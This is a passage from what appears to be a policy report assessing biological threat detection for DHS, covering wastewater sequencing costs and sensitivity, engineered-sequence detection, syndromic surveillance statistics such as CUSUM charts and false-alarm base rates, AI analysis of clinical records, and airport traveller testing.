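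If the virus is ten times rarer, at 1 in a billion, the laboratory should expect one viral read. The probability of getting two or fewer is e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 92%, so the chance of finding the virus falls to 8%. The laboratory would need about 8.4 billion reads to bring that chance back to 99%. When sequencing is the main expense, finding a virus that is ten times rarer costs roughly ten times as much.

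The laboratory can get around this by adding up reads over several weeks, which delays the warning, or by removing other genetic material before sequencing, which increases the virus's share.

Two samples from the same sewer can differ more than the formula predicts, because genetic material clumps and some is lost in processing. A laboratory that expects 10 reads will therefore probably miss the virus more than 0.3% of the time. Three reads may also be too few to rule out contamination. A vendor should say how many reads trigger an alert, because doubling that number roughly doubles the sequencing needed.

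### How many people must be infected

A virus's share of reads depends on how many people are infected. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this relationship in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (The Lancet Microbe, 2025). They combined 481 untargeted samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how common 11 human viruses had been in the same places at the same times. They then used a statistical model to estimate what share of the reads each virus would make up if 1% of the population had it, or caught it in a given week.

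For SARS-CoV-2, with 1% of people newly infected in a week, the expected share of reads from the virus ranged from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million. A sample of a billion reads would therefore contain an average of about 0.4 viral reads at the low end and 240 at the high end. The chance of getting at least three would be under 1% at the low end and practically 100% at the high end. Grimm and colleagues think the likely reasons for the range include laboratory methods and differences between sewers, such as how much stormwater they carry and how long waste spends in the pipes. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product will be as sensitive in one city as it was in another.

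They then estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site and collecting 100 reads of a virus by the time a certain share of the population had been infected. The ranges below reflect the different conditions in the studies.

| Virus and method | Cost to detect by 1% infected | Cost to detect by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
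| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and people shed a lot of it into sewage.

Enrichment uses manufactured probes that stick to the genetic material of chosen viruses, so that the laboratory can wash away much of the rest. It made early detection of SARS-CoV-2 at least 24 times cheaper in the two studies that used it. But the probes covered only about 40 respiratory viruses, and Grimm and colleagues warn that enrichment may make unexpected viruses harder to find. A vendor could truthfully quote a low price for enriched sequencing and also claim that sequencing finds unknown organisms, even though the low price applies only to viruses the probes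 target. A broader set of probes might be a reasonable compromise. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* described plans to try a panel of more than a million probes for over 3,000 genomes, which might catch new viruses descended from known ones.

Sequencing has grown much deeper since the studies that Grimm and colleagues used, which contained about 7 billion reads in total. In *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) released data from CASPER, a coalition of laboratories that sequences about a billion read pairs per sample. The release covers 1,206 samples from December 2023 to December 2025, taken at 27 sites that serve 13 million people in nine states.

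Only about 1 in 10,000 of CASPER's reads come from viruses that infect humans, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). McLaren estimates that detecting SARS-CoV-2 in a city sample when 1 in 1,000 people are infected takes roughly $1,000 of sequencing. Weekly sequencing would therefore cost about $52,000 a year per site, before staff and other laboratory costs. Aircraft waste may be cheaper to search because it contains fewer sewer bacteria.

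CASPER has also found much rarer infections. According to the case report quoted by rhinformatics (2026), it detected measles that appeared to come from a single case in an area with more than a million people and a wastewater flow of over 300 million gallons a day. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 more times. These detections show that the method can sometimes find one infected person, but they don't measure its sensitivity. SecureBio Detection acknowledges that to estimate sensitivity, it would need to know how many of the monitored areas had measles cases that the network missed.

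Much of this evidence comes from one group, SecureBio Detection (formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory), whose researchers wrote or helped write the sensitivity study, the CASPER data release and METAGENE-1. They have published a lot of data and code, and some of their cost estimates are unfavorable to their own method, which makes them more credible. DHS should still want an outside group to repeat the tests before relying on them.

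### Recognising engineered sequences

Genetic engineering can leave traces, such as a piece of one organism's DNA inside another's. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a two-step search for these traces. Software first flags "chimeras", reads that appear to join material from different sources. A second program then uses overlapping reads to extend the flagged sequence in both directions, so an analyst can see what surrounds the join.

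An early version produced few enough alerts for people to check. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* reported 14 alerts from 35 billion wastewater read pairs in 2024. Reviewers quickly dismissed 13 as false positives, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. At the same rate, CASPER's 1.2 trillion read pairs would have produced about 480 alerts, about 450 of them false. People could check that many over two years if each took a few minutes, but a national network would produce many more.

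Even the correct alert detected something harmless, since laboratories routinely use engineered pieces of HIV as tools. SecureBio later found an engineered cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, and traced it to vaccine development at one of its sites. As with BioWatch's false alarms, the DNA was present, but there was no attack. A city with many biotechnology companies will regularly have engineered DNA in its sewers, so the operator of a detection system will need to know whom to call about it.

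Machine learning can find subtler traces of engineering than a simple join. In a 2021 competition, the best system matched engineered plasmids (small circles of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) to the correct laboratory among more than 1,300 in 82% of cases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). All the sequences in the competition were already known to be engineered, but almost none of the fragments in wastewater are, so a wastewater system must first determine whether a fragment is engineered.

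The main American attempt to solve that problem was FELIX, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The best system was 70% accurate on the final test set, according to *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities*. That set included some deliberately strange samples, so the figure may understate performance on ordinary ones. Still, a system with a similar error rate could not screen a billion reads on its own. The programme passed its software to three government organisations, including the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a laboratory built for DHS. DHS could therefore use the software as a baseline for judging new products.

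Better test data may matter more than better models. The Bulletin article points out that current detectors tend to specialise in one form of engineering, that few engineered pathogen genomes are available for training, and that databases of natural sequences contain mislabelled engineered ones. It recommends testing on short fragments as well as whole genomes, since wastewater sequencing mostly produces fragments. A vendor that answers "yes" to DHS's question about engineered threats should report results for fragments in real wastewater, including the number of false alerts. Someone could try to disguise the signs of engineering, so a negative result can't prove that an organism is natural.

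### Host-response tests

DHS lists host-response tools first among its examples for detecting unknown threats. When a virus infects a cell, the cell releases proteins called interferons, which switch on defensive genes in other cells. Bacterial infections tend to produce a different pattern. A host-response test measures a small set of these genes or proteins, usually in blood, and an algorithm uses the levels to estimate the probability that the patient has a viral infection, a bacterial infection or neither. Because many viruses provoke a similar reaction, the test may detect an infection with a new virus.

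For the same reason, it can't identify the virus. Influenza and a new virus could give much the same result, and in winter nearly all the positives would come from ordinary infections. Vaccination and some autoimmune diseases can also switch on some of the same genes.

The test would be more useful alongside ordinary diagnostics. Suppose 200 feverish patients at a hospital show a viral response, and standard tests find a known virus in 180 of them. The laboratory then has to sequence only the 20 unexplained cases. Sequencing a swab from a sick patient is also usually easier than sequencing sewage, because much less other genetic material is mixed in with the virus.

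The test can't find anything until someone is infected and has a reason to give blood, so it suits hospitals, or first responders after a suspected exposure, better than a railway station. The maker should show results from hospitals that took no part in developing the test and for infections absent from its training data, because without those results the claim that it works for unknown organisms is only a prediction.

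### The Johns Hopkins assessment

The federal government already pays for a large wastewater monitoring network, but most of it can't find unknown organisms. Most programmes use PCR to look for expected diseases such as measles and influenza, and only a small number use untargeted sequencing, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). The report, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and dated 1 June, followed an April meeting of 30 scientists, policymakers and surveillance experts.

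The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. The money supported airport testing and about 1,500 sampling sites covering roughly 45% of the population. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Programmes also use different methods and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to combine. In some cases, airport results don't routinely reach the nearest city.

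Adalja and colleagues recommend a national strategy, common standards, targets for how quickly results arrive, and returning funding to $360 million a year. They also want a larger trial of untargeted sequencing and a programme to find out whether wastewater can reveal engineered threats, which mostly privately funded groups are studying on a very small scale. Adalja and colleagues addressed their recommendations to DHS's CWMD Office, which no longer existed.

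There is a strong case for better standards, but a weaker one for a budget of exactly $360 million. That figure is simply what CDC used to spend, and some of the companies and laboratories at the meeting could benefit from it. The paper recommends reviewing the past five years of data to learn which methods detected which outbreaks, and it would make sense to do that before setting the budget.

The assessment reports that untargeted sequencing in Houston can cost as little as $500 a sample. At that price, two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for a thousand sites. That is about two-thirds of BioWatch's average annual budget from 2018 to 2020. But $500 would buy only half of the sequencing in McLaren's estimate, even if the laboratory work were free. The assessment doesn't give the number of reads behind the Houston price, so readers can't tell how many people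 would have to be infected before a $500 test detected anything.

### Whether sequencing can give a useful warning

Critics say sequencing is too slow, too expensive and too noisy. It is too slow for some threats. Adalja and colleagues say that untargeted sequencing typically takes at least several days. As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying a local health partner was seven days. SecureBio Detection thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment, for which it is raising money. If an anthrax attack made many people critically ill within two days, even three days would be too late to treat most of the victims.

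A virus that spreads from person to person leaves more time for detection. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many infections. That is a serious increase, but the warning is still valuable if doctors would otherwise take a month to notice the outbreak. Adalja and colleagues report that wastewater monitoring in Houston found measles before anyone reported a case.

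The cost of detecting a virus by sequencing depends on how early the buyer wants to find it. Based on the data that Grimm and colleagues used, untargeted sequencing looked prohibitively expensive for finding a respiratory virus after 100 infections in a city of a million. McLaren more recently estimated that a large city could afford to find one when 1,000 people are infected. DHS doesn't say in its request how early it wants a warning, and it can't compare prices until it specifies this.

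The evidence on noise is mixed. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) found untargeted wastewater sequencing too insensitive for tracking variants. As Grimm and colleagues point out, the same study found it good enough to tell whether a virus was present, which is what an early warning requires. A later Missouri study sequenced much more deeply, with about 1.1 billion reads in each of 78 weekly samples. Its SARS-CoV-2 counts were only a rough guide to how much virus there was. They explained 42% to 47% of the variation in a PCR-based measure, according to a review on PREreview. But the study also detected H5N1 bird flu and found that influenza C was unusually common one winter, neither of which the researchers had expected.

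Contamination is a harder problem because it can produce convincing false discoveries. *AliMarko*, a 2025 paper on virus-identification software, describes a case in which a mouse virus contaminating laboratory samples led researchers to wrongly link the virus to chronic fatigue syndrome. Testing blank samples, repeating the sampling and using a second laboratory help, but they add time.

On balance, sequencing is a poor replacement for BioWatch but a good way to watch for a spreading virus that nobody has a test for. But its ability to find an unfamiliar organism remains mostly untested, because the wastewater detections described here were all of known pathogens that closely matched something in a reference library. If sequencing did find an unfamiliar organism, laboratories could use the sequence to design a PCR test, which would be much faster and cheaper to run across the country. SecureBio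 Detection is already discussing how to shorten the time between finding a new threat and having a validated PCR test for it.

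## Spotting unusual patterns in health data

Syndromic surveillance uses the records hospitals already keep of why each patient came in. Software counts the visits for symptoms such as fever or trouble breathing and flags a count that is higher than expected for that place and date. By contrast, wastewater sequencing takes days, and host-response tests need a patient's blood.

A new vendor would compete with systems that already cover most of the country. Hospitals send health departments each visit's complaint, diagnosis codes and location, without the patient's identity, and the departments share these data with the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). CDC's *About NSSP* reports that 85% of American emergency departments take part and that their data often arrive within 24 hours. Epic, which sells health record software, planned to start county-level outbreak alerts in spring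 2026, using a database of more than 300 million patient records, according to *Epic to launch disease outbreak alerts* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Much of the everyday value of these systems comes from finding individual cases. Florida Department of Health's *ESSENCE-FL* (2026) credits the state's system with identifying 14% of Florida's reported dengue cases in 2025 and 140 carbon monoxide poisonings after two hurricanes. Staff can find such cases by searching for a condition they already have in mind. Anomaly detection is harder because it involves finding a rise that nobody was looking for.

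### Setting a baseline and a threshold

An anomaly detector starts by estimating how many visits to expect. Visits vary with the weekday, the season and public holidays, so a plain yearly average would cause false alarms every winter. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes RAMMIE, a detection method that England's public health agency built. It fits a regression to past daily counts, with terms for the day of the week, the month and holidays, and adjusts for how many providers are reporting.

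The effects in this kind of model multiply. Suppose a hospital averages 40 fever visits a day, Mondays run 20% above average, and January runs 50% above. The expected count for a Monday in January is then 40 × 1.2 × 1.5, or 72. Eighty visits would be ordinary on that day but very unusual on a Sunday in July.

The software then subtracts the expected count from the actual count and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much counts normally vary from day to day. It raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold, often three.

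The simplest version of CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) calculates its baseline from only the previous seven days. A health department can start using it within about a week, but the method doesn't account for the season. After an unusually steady week, the estimated standard deviation is too small, so an ordinary day can set off an alarm.

### A cumulative sum chart

A one-day threshold can miss an outbreak that adds a few patients every day, because each day's count is judged alone. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, contrast this with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the evidence over several days. Health workers in Tianjin used one to watch for flu-like illness in schools. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* gives the formula:

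S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (x(t) − (μ + kσ)) ÷ σ)

Here x(t) is today's count, μ is the expected count and σ is the standard deviation. S(t−1) is yesterday's running total. The allowance k sets how much excess to ignore, and the "max" stops the total from falling below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later outbreak. The chart signals when S passes a chosen threshold, h.

Suppose a hospital expects 40 visits a day with a standard deviation of 8, and analysts set k at 0.5 and h at 4. A day's count then adds to the total only if it is above 44 (40 + 0.5 × 8).

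| Day | Visits | (Visits − 44) ÷ 8 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50 | +0.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 46 | +0.25 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 54 | +1.25 | 3.25 |
| 7 | 56 | +1.50 | 4.75 (alarm) |

The chart signals on day 7. A one-day threshold of three standard deviations would be 64 visits, and no day came close to it.

Analysts often choose h and k by the average run length, which SAS, a statistical software company, defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. This number should be high when nothing is wrong and low after a real rise. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, the chart above gives a false alarm about once every 336 days and takes about 8 days to signal a lasting rise of one standard deviation. Raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every 930 days but increases the detection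 time to about 10 days.

A chart that produces one false alarm in 930 days at a single hospital would produce about 39 a year if a hundred hospitals ran it.

### Why most alarms are false

The same problem affects any detector that makes many decisions about a rare event. A network that tests 100 sites daily, for example, runs 36,500 tests a year. At 99.9% specificity, it would give about 36 false alarms a year. If one real event occurs each decade and the network catches it 90% of the time, it averages 0.09 true alarms a year, so about 1 alarm in 400 is real.

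Holding false alarms to one a year would require a specificity of about 99.997%. The operator could achieve this by raising the alarm threshold, but the network would then miss more events. If the counts follow a bell curve, its chance of catching an event that it caught 90% of the time at the old threshold would fall to about 63%. Even at the higher threshold, only about 1 alarm in 17 would be real.

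A high share of false alarms is tolerable if someone can dismiss each one from a desk in ten minutes, but not if every alarm sends investigators to several hospitals.

### Tests on simulated and historical outbreaks

Researchers usually insert artificial outbreaks into health data and count how many the software catches, as BD21's developers did with sensor readings. Noufaily and colleagues also simulated the background data. They created 16 types of daily data, such as calls about diarrhoea and emergency visits for heart problems, and added outbreaks lasting about three weeks.

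The average specificity ranged from 81.2% for one version of EARS to 98.1% for Farrington Flexible, a regression method that England uses for weekly laboratory reports. RAMMIE reached 95.3% and typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. In the 100-site network, a specificity of 98.1% would mean about 690 false alarms a year, and 95.3% would mean about 1,700. Some of RAMMIE's false alarms in the study were probably responses to simulated seasonal epidemics. The researchers didn't count these as targets, though a health department might well want to know about real ones.

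The study also shows how a test's design can make a product look better than it is. Every method had a positive predictive value above 97% because each simulated series of 343 days contained exactly one outbreak, so Noufaily and colleagues warn that the figure isn't very informative. A vendor could report a similar figure from its own simulations without that warning.

Real background data make a better test because they include reporting errors and odd weeks that a simulation may leave out. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) added 310 artificial outbreaks to actual counts from the Seattle area. It set all six methods to the same alert rate, 1 day in 100, so that no method could look more sensitive just by raising more alarms. But the researchers still chose the shapes of the outbreaks.

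Retrospective studies use real outbreaks instead of artificial ones. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) uses almost 14 years of reports of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. Two epidemiologists marked 15 outbreaks on graphs of the data, and the researchers compared these with the alarms raised by the detection methods. At about one false alarm every six months, the best method caught 60% of the outbreaks within their first week, and at one every three years, the best caught 27%. This is good evidence from real data of the trade-off between early detection and fewer false alarms, although 15 outbreaks is a small number and experts had to judge when each one began.

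Researchers also define sensitivity in different ways. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, a French study of influenza, counted an outbreak as detected if the software flagged at least one day of it. Noufaily and colleagues defined sensitivity as the share of outbreak days flagged. By the French definition, a system that signals once in the sixth week of an epidemic scores the same as one that signals on the second day, so a vendor also needs to report how long detection took.

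### What scan statistics and AI add

Scan statistics help when an outbreak is spread thinly over several places. Suppose three neighbouring districts each have 6 cases when 3 were expected. Any one district would have 6 or more by chance about 8% of the time, so none stands out. Together they have 18 cases when 9 were expected, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

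Scan software scores a very large number of combinations of place and time. Each score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a raised rate explains the data for that place and time than the normal rate does. Some combinations will score high by chance, so the software repeats the search on randomly generated data with no outbreak to find how often chance alone produces a score as high.

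*AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (Goncalves, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) combined scan statistics with machine learning, using records of 4.5 million Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California. The models predicted a patient's diagnosis from prescriptions, laboratory orders, notes and other records before a doctor entered it. The researchers added the high-confidence predictions to the diagnosed cases and ran the scan for each day from 2014 to 2022. They detected 41 of 123 outbreaks between 1 and 24 days earlier than with diagnosed cases alone, and flagged 12 false outbreaks over the nine years.

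Those numbers are impressive, but somewhat less so than they first appear. The study defined an "outbreak" as a cluster that the same scan found in the diagnosed cases, whether or not health officials had confirmed it. The researchers also set the alarm thresholds to limit false outbreaks over the study period, which partly explains the low false-alarm rate. For each disease, they reported the better of two models, but a health department could not have known in advance which one that would be. The longest lead was for syphilis. The average lead was only 1 to 1.5 days for unspecified stomach and respiratory illness, which is probably how an unknown disease would first appear in the records.

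The models also needed past cases of each disease. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, a 2025 review, found that most machine learning in this field is supervised, meaning it learns from examples with known outcomes. That works for influenza or COVID-19. One such model used ambulance service records in Lombardy to find where COVID-19 was spreading, with a sensitivity of about 80%, according to *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*. No one has comparable records from biological attacks.

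Language models can make symptom counts more accurate. Doctors describe many symptoms in their notes that never reach the diagnosis codes, and a simple keyword search can mistake "no fever" for fever. McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, asked GPT-4 to find 11 symptoms in emergency department notes. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 91% on notes from Boston and 94% on notes from Indiana, compared with 45% and 27% for diagnosis codes. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably do at least as well. But the study didn't test how soon a detector using these counts would notice an outbreak.

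Other methods look for new combinations of symptoms in the text. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for New York City that groups words that tend to appear together. It sets aside the groups common in older records and scans for clusters of the rest by hospital, hour, age and sex. City health staff, who did not know which method had produced each cluster, judged 64% of the system's top 500 clusters meaningful, compared with 49% of the top 500 from a keyword method, which often flagged misspellings.

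Most of the meaningful clusters were still of little use. Staff considered only 26 of the system's top 200 highly relevant to public health, and many of the others involved traffic accidents or drunkenness. In a second trial, staff could tell the system what to ignore, and the number of clusters resembling ones they had already rejected fell from 78 to 3. Blind rating is a good way to measure whether alerts are worth reading, but it can't reveal outbreaks that the system missed.

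The closest test of detecting an unknown disease comes from the Netherlands. In *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care using BERT*, Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert family doctors' notes into numbers. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary notes. The software flagged notes that this network rebuilt badly, then grouped similar ones. Among consultations from January and February 2020, before the first confirmed Dutch COVID-19 case, it found a cluster of eight with words such as "cough", "headache" and "metallic flavour".

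The software also found 31 clusters besides that one in the same two months. The researchers knew in hindsight which cluster looked like COVID-19, but an official in February 2020 would have had to choose among 32, and the study had no test results showing that the eight patients in that cluster were infected. In another test, the researchers added 30 invented West Nile virus consultations, and the software flagged 29 of them. The data averaged only about 4,100 consultations a month, so 30 similar cases made a fairly large outbreak. The software found no clusters in July 2022, a month without known outbreaks, but one month is too short to establish a false-alarm rate.

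There is still little research on this problem. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease*, a review of language software for clinical records, found only three papers on emerging or unknown diseases, including the New York one.

An AI system in daily use in Shanghai has searched records from more than 400 medical institutions since October 2025 for pneumonia that might signal a new disease. It uses over 20 indicators, such as several sick people at one address. By September 2026, it had identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged about 1,700 as potential risks, according to the China Youth Daily report *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (刘, 2026). Investigators ruled out unexplained pneumonia in all the flagged cases.

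That is about five alarms a day for nearly a year without a real event, roughly as the base-rate calculation predicts. *用好“数智”技术 让传染病监测预警网更灵敏*, a Xinhua news agency report by 顾, 许 and 栗 (2026), describes one alarm involving three pneumonia patients in neighbouring buildings who turned out to have had no close contact. Xinhua gave a lower total of about 1,300 alarms and said staff had cleared them all within 24 hours, while 刘 put the average initial investigation at three days. Either way, a large city has shown it can handle this workload. Whether the system would catch a new disease is still unknown, because none has appeared.

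### When the baseline breaks

All these methods rely on the near future resembling the past unless there is an outbreak. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from internet searches, is the best-known failure. At first its estimates matched official reports and even preceded them. Goncalves and colleagues recount that changes in the underlying data then led to spurious results, and Google discontinued it. This kind of decline is called drift.

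Large gatherings make a baseline less reliable because it doesn't account for the visitors. During a World Cup match or the Olympics, emergency visits rise for injuries, alcohol and heat as well as infections, so a simultaneous rise in unrelated complaints suggests extra people more than disease. Analysts can track the share of visits that involve fever instead of the number, but a wave of injuries would then lower that share and could hide a real outbreak. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial of automated surveillance at 12 of Sydney's 49 emergency departments for the 2003 Rugby World Cup. A system installed just before such an event has little history to build a baseline from, which is a reason to start well before the 2028 Olympics.

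A change in coding usually causes a more abrupt shift in the data. If a hospital begins to record "viral illness" where it used to record "fever", the count for viral illness jumps and the count for fever drops on the same day. The hospital's total visits stay about the same, and the counts at neighbouring hospitals don't change.

Missing reports can hide an outbreak or cause a false alarm. Suppose ten hospitals normally report 40 visits each per day, or 400 in total, and two stop sending data for a week. The daily total falls to 320, and a seven-day baseline falls with it. An outbreak that added 80 visits a day that week would only bring the total back to normal. If there is no outbreak and the two hospitals reconnect, the return to 400 is more than four standard deviations above the new baseline, assuming ordinary random variation. Analysts can recognize this false alarm because the total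 jumps on the day the two hospitals return, while the other eight report the same numbers as before.

Sometimes the extra patients are real but there is no new disease. After Hurricane Sandy closed clinics in New York in 2012, people who needed dialysis or methadone went to emergency departments instead, and the system that Nobles and colleagues tested on the old records detected this shift. Because COVID-19 badly disrupted ordinary care in Brazil, *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* uses a method that needs only 8 or 12 weeks of past data.

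A short baseline recovers quickly from such disruptions, but outbreaks distort it more. Salmon and colleagues show that after a 2011 salmonella outbreak in Germany, the EARS threshold rose so high that EARS would have missed a smaller outbreak immediately afterwards. Farrington Flexible reduces this problem by giving less weight to past outbreaks. A buyer should ask how a product handles each of these cases, and how many of its past alarms came from faults in the data.

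### Comparison with clinicians

There is some evidence that these systems can give the early warning their makers promise. In a ten-month trial at seven Virginia emergency departments, a CUSUM chart showed the start of the influenza season before the regular reporting network did, according to *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records*. The method suits influenza because the disease sends many people to hospital with similar symptoms and doctors have little reason to report each case.

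When a disease is rare and severe, a doctor may diagnose the first case before software detects the outbreak. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) added 3,000 simulated outbreaks to real clinic records from the Norfolk, Virginia, area. They compared the time when software using a forecasting model and CUSUM chart detected each outbreak with the time of the first positive blood culture, which they used as a proxy for a doctor's diagnosis. At 90% specificity, or one false alarm every 10 days, the software was first in 51% to 59% of the simulations, and the average gain was about a day. At 97.5%, or one false alarm every 40 days, it was first in only 19% to 28%, and the average gain fell to about 8 hours.

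One false alarm every 40 days is still a lot for a national system, because it would mean about 290 a year across 32 metropolitan areas, the number BioWatch covered in 2025. Buckeridge and colleagues also point out that some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel out the whole gain. The percentages are rough because they depend on assumptions about how often doctors order blood cultures, but the comparison is the most direct evidence here on who would notice an attack first.

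During nine months of syndromic surveillance in Westchester County, New York, health officials learned of several unusual events because emergency staff telephoned them, according to *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*. A doctor can raise the alarm over one patient with a strange illness, whereas a one-day threshold of three standard deviations in the CUSUM example above would require more than 24 extra patients at one hospital.

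Software is most likely to detect an outbreak before doctors do when the illness is mild or looks like a common one, and the patients are spread among so many doctors that none sees enough cases to worry. For a severe illness with distinctive signs, a vendor claiming early warning should show the dates of both its alarm and the first doctor's report for every outbreak in its test, including those where the software was not first.

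## Combining travel, border, supply-chain and farm data

DHS also wants to use data from outside hospitals and clinics, and its request lists transportation, border, supply-chain and agricultural data among the 13 possible sources. Most of these data belong to organisations that collect them for other reasons, and a change in any one source is usually weak evidence of disease. DHS hopes that software can combine several weak signals into a strong one, which is called data fusion.

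| Data | What they can indicate | Who holds them | Delays and gaps | Harmless events that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Which pathogens travellers are carrying | CDC and its contractors | About 7 to 10 days for sequencing; volunteers at a few airports | Arrival of a strain that never spreads widely |
| Transportation | Where a known outbreak could spread next | Airlines, data companies, US Customs and Border Protection | Often weekly; no health information | Holidays, new routes, sporting events |
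| Agriculture | Sick animals, contaminated food | Farmers, vets, laboratories, the Department of Agriculture | Weeks to months; owners may not report | Hot weather, poor feed, common infections |
| Supply chain | Possibly unusual demand for medicines | Manufacturers, distributors, shops | Largely unmeasured | Discounts, shortages, stockpiling |

### Testing travellers at the border

Border data have the best evidence of the four, because CDC has tested arriving air passengers since 2021. Its Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance programme asks people on international flights to give two nasal swabs anonymously. *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant* describes how the laboratory mixes one swab from each person with swabs from up to nine others and runs a single PCR test on the mixture. If the test is positive, the laboratory sequences the virus, then tests the second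 swabs one by one to find its source. Pooling saves many tests when infections are rare. If 1% of travellers are infected, about 90% of ten-person pools will be negative, and the laboratory will need about two tests on average for every ten people.

On 10 August 2023, a passenger returning from Japan gave swabs at Dulles airport, near Washington. The laboratory found a new COVID-19 variant in the pooled samples on the 17th and traced it to one swab on the 20th. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) reports similar times of one to two days for PCR and up to ten days for a full sequence. The three authors work for CDC and the two companies that help run the programme.

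More than a million travellers had volunteered for the programme by January 2026. That month, CDC (2026) reported that the programme had published the first two sequences of a new influenza strain seven days before the third appeared.

Shakya, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several data sources for a single variant in *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*. The airport programme found BA.3.2 on 27 June 2025. City wastewater monitoring first found it on 11 November, and the first known American patient gave a sample no earlier than 4 December, more than five months after the airport detection. Part of that gap probably reflects weak monitoring of patients, since laboratories have sequenced far fewer patient samples since 2023. The airport detection was correct, but officials couldn't tell from it whether the variant would matter. By mid-March 2026, BA.3.2 hadn't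 caused a large American wave and made up about 0.55% of sequences collected in national surveillance since December.

Relying on volunteers can leave large gaps. In 2021, California ran its own pilot at San Francisco airport, mostly by handing out home tests. *A Pilot Surveillance Program to Identify Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants in International Travelers* (Foote, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.1% of about 893,000 arriving passengers enrolled, and only about a quarter of those reported a result. Thirty-three people tested positive. The state sequenced ten viruses, all of the variant already dominant in California. At those rates, if 100 arriving passengers had carried a new variant, the pilot would have had about a 16% chance of sequencing at least one of them.

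CDC avoids much of this loss by collecting swabs at the airport, but the share of passengers it tests still matters. *Simulation Study of Surveillance Strategies for Faster Detection of Novel SARS-CoV-2 Variants* estimated that testing 10% of arrivals in England would find a new variant 26 days sooner than existing community surveillance. A vendor that promises a similar lead should say what share of passengers it expects to test.

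Aircraft wastewater can be sampled without volunteers. According to *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness*, waste from one plane can link a pathogen to a route, whereas airport sewage also includes waste from workers and terminals. CDC samples single aircraft as well as disposal points where waste from several planes mixes. The mixed samples cover more people but make the route harder to identify. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* showed over six months that two connected airports could run such a system together, though the teams had trouble coordinating across the border. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* modeled 20 airports around the world and found that choosing less busy airports generally delayed detection.

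CDC's programme still looks mainly for known pathogens. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) lists eight participating airports and names SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus as the priority viruses. CDC also screens aircraft wastewater by PCR and sequences only the positive samples, so it could miss an unknown virus. The programme doesn't cover people who arrive by land or sea.

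### Counting passengers

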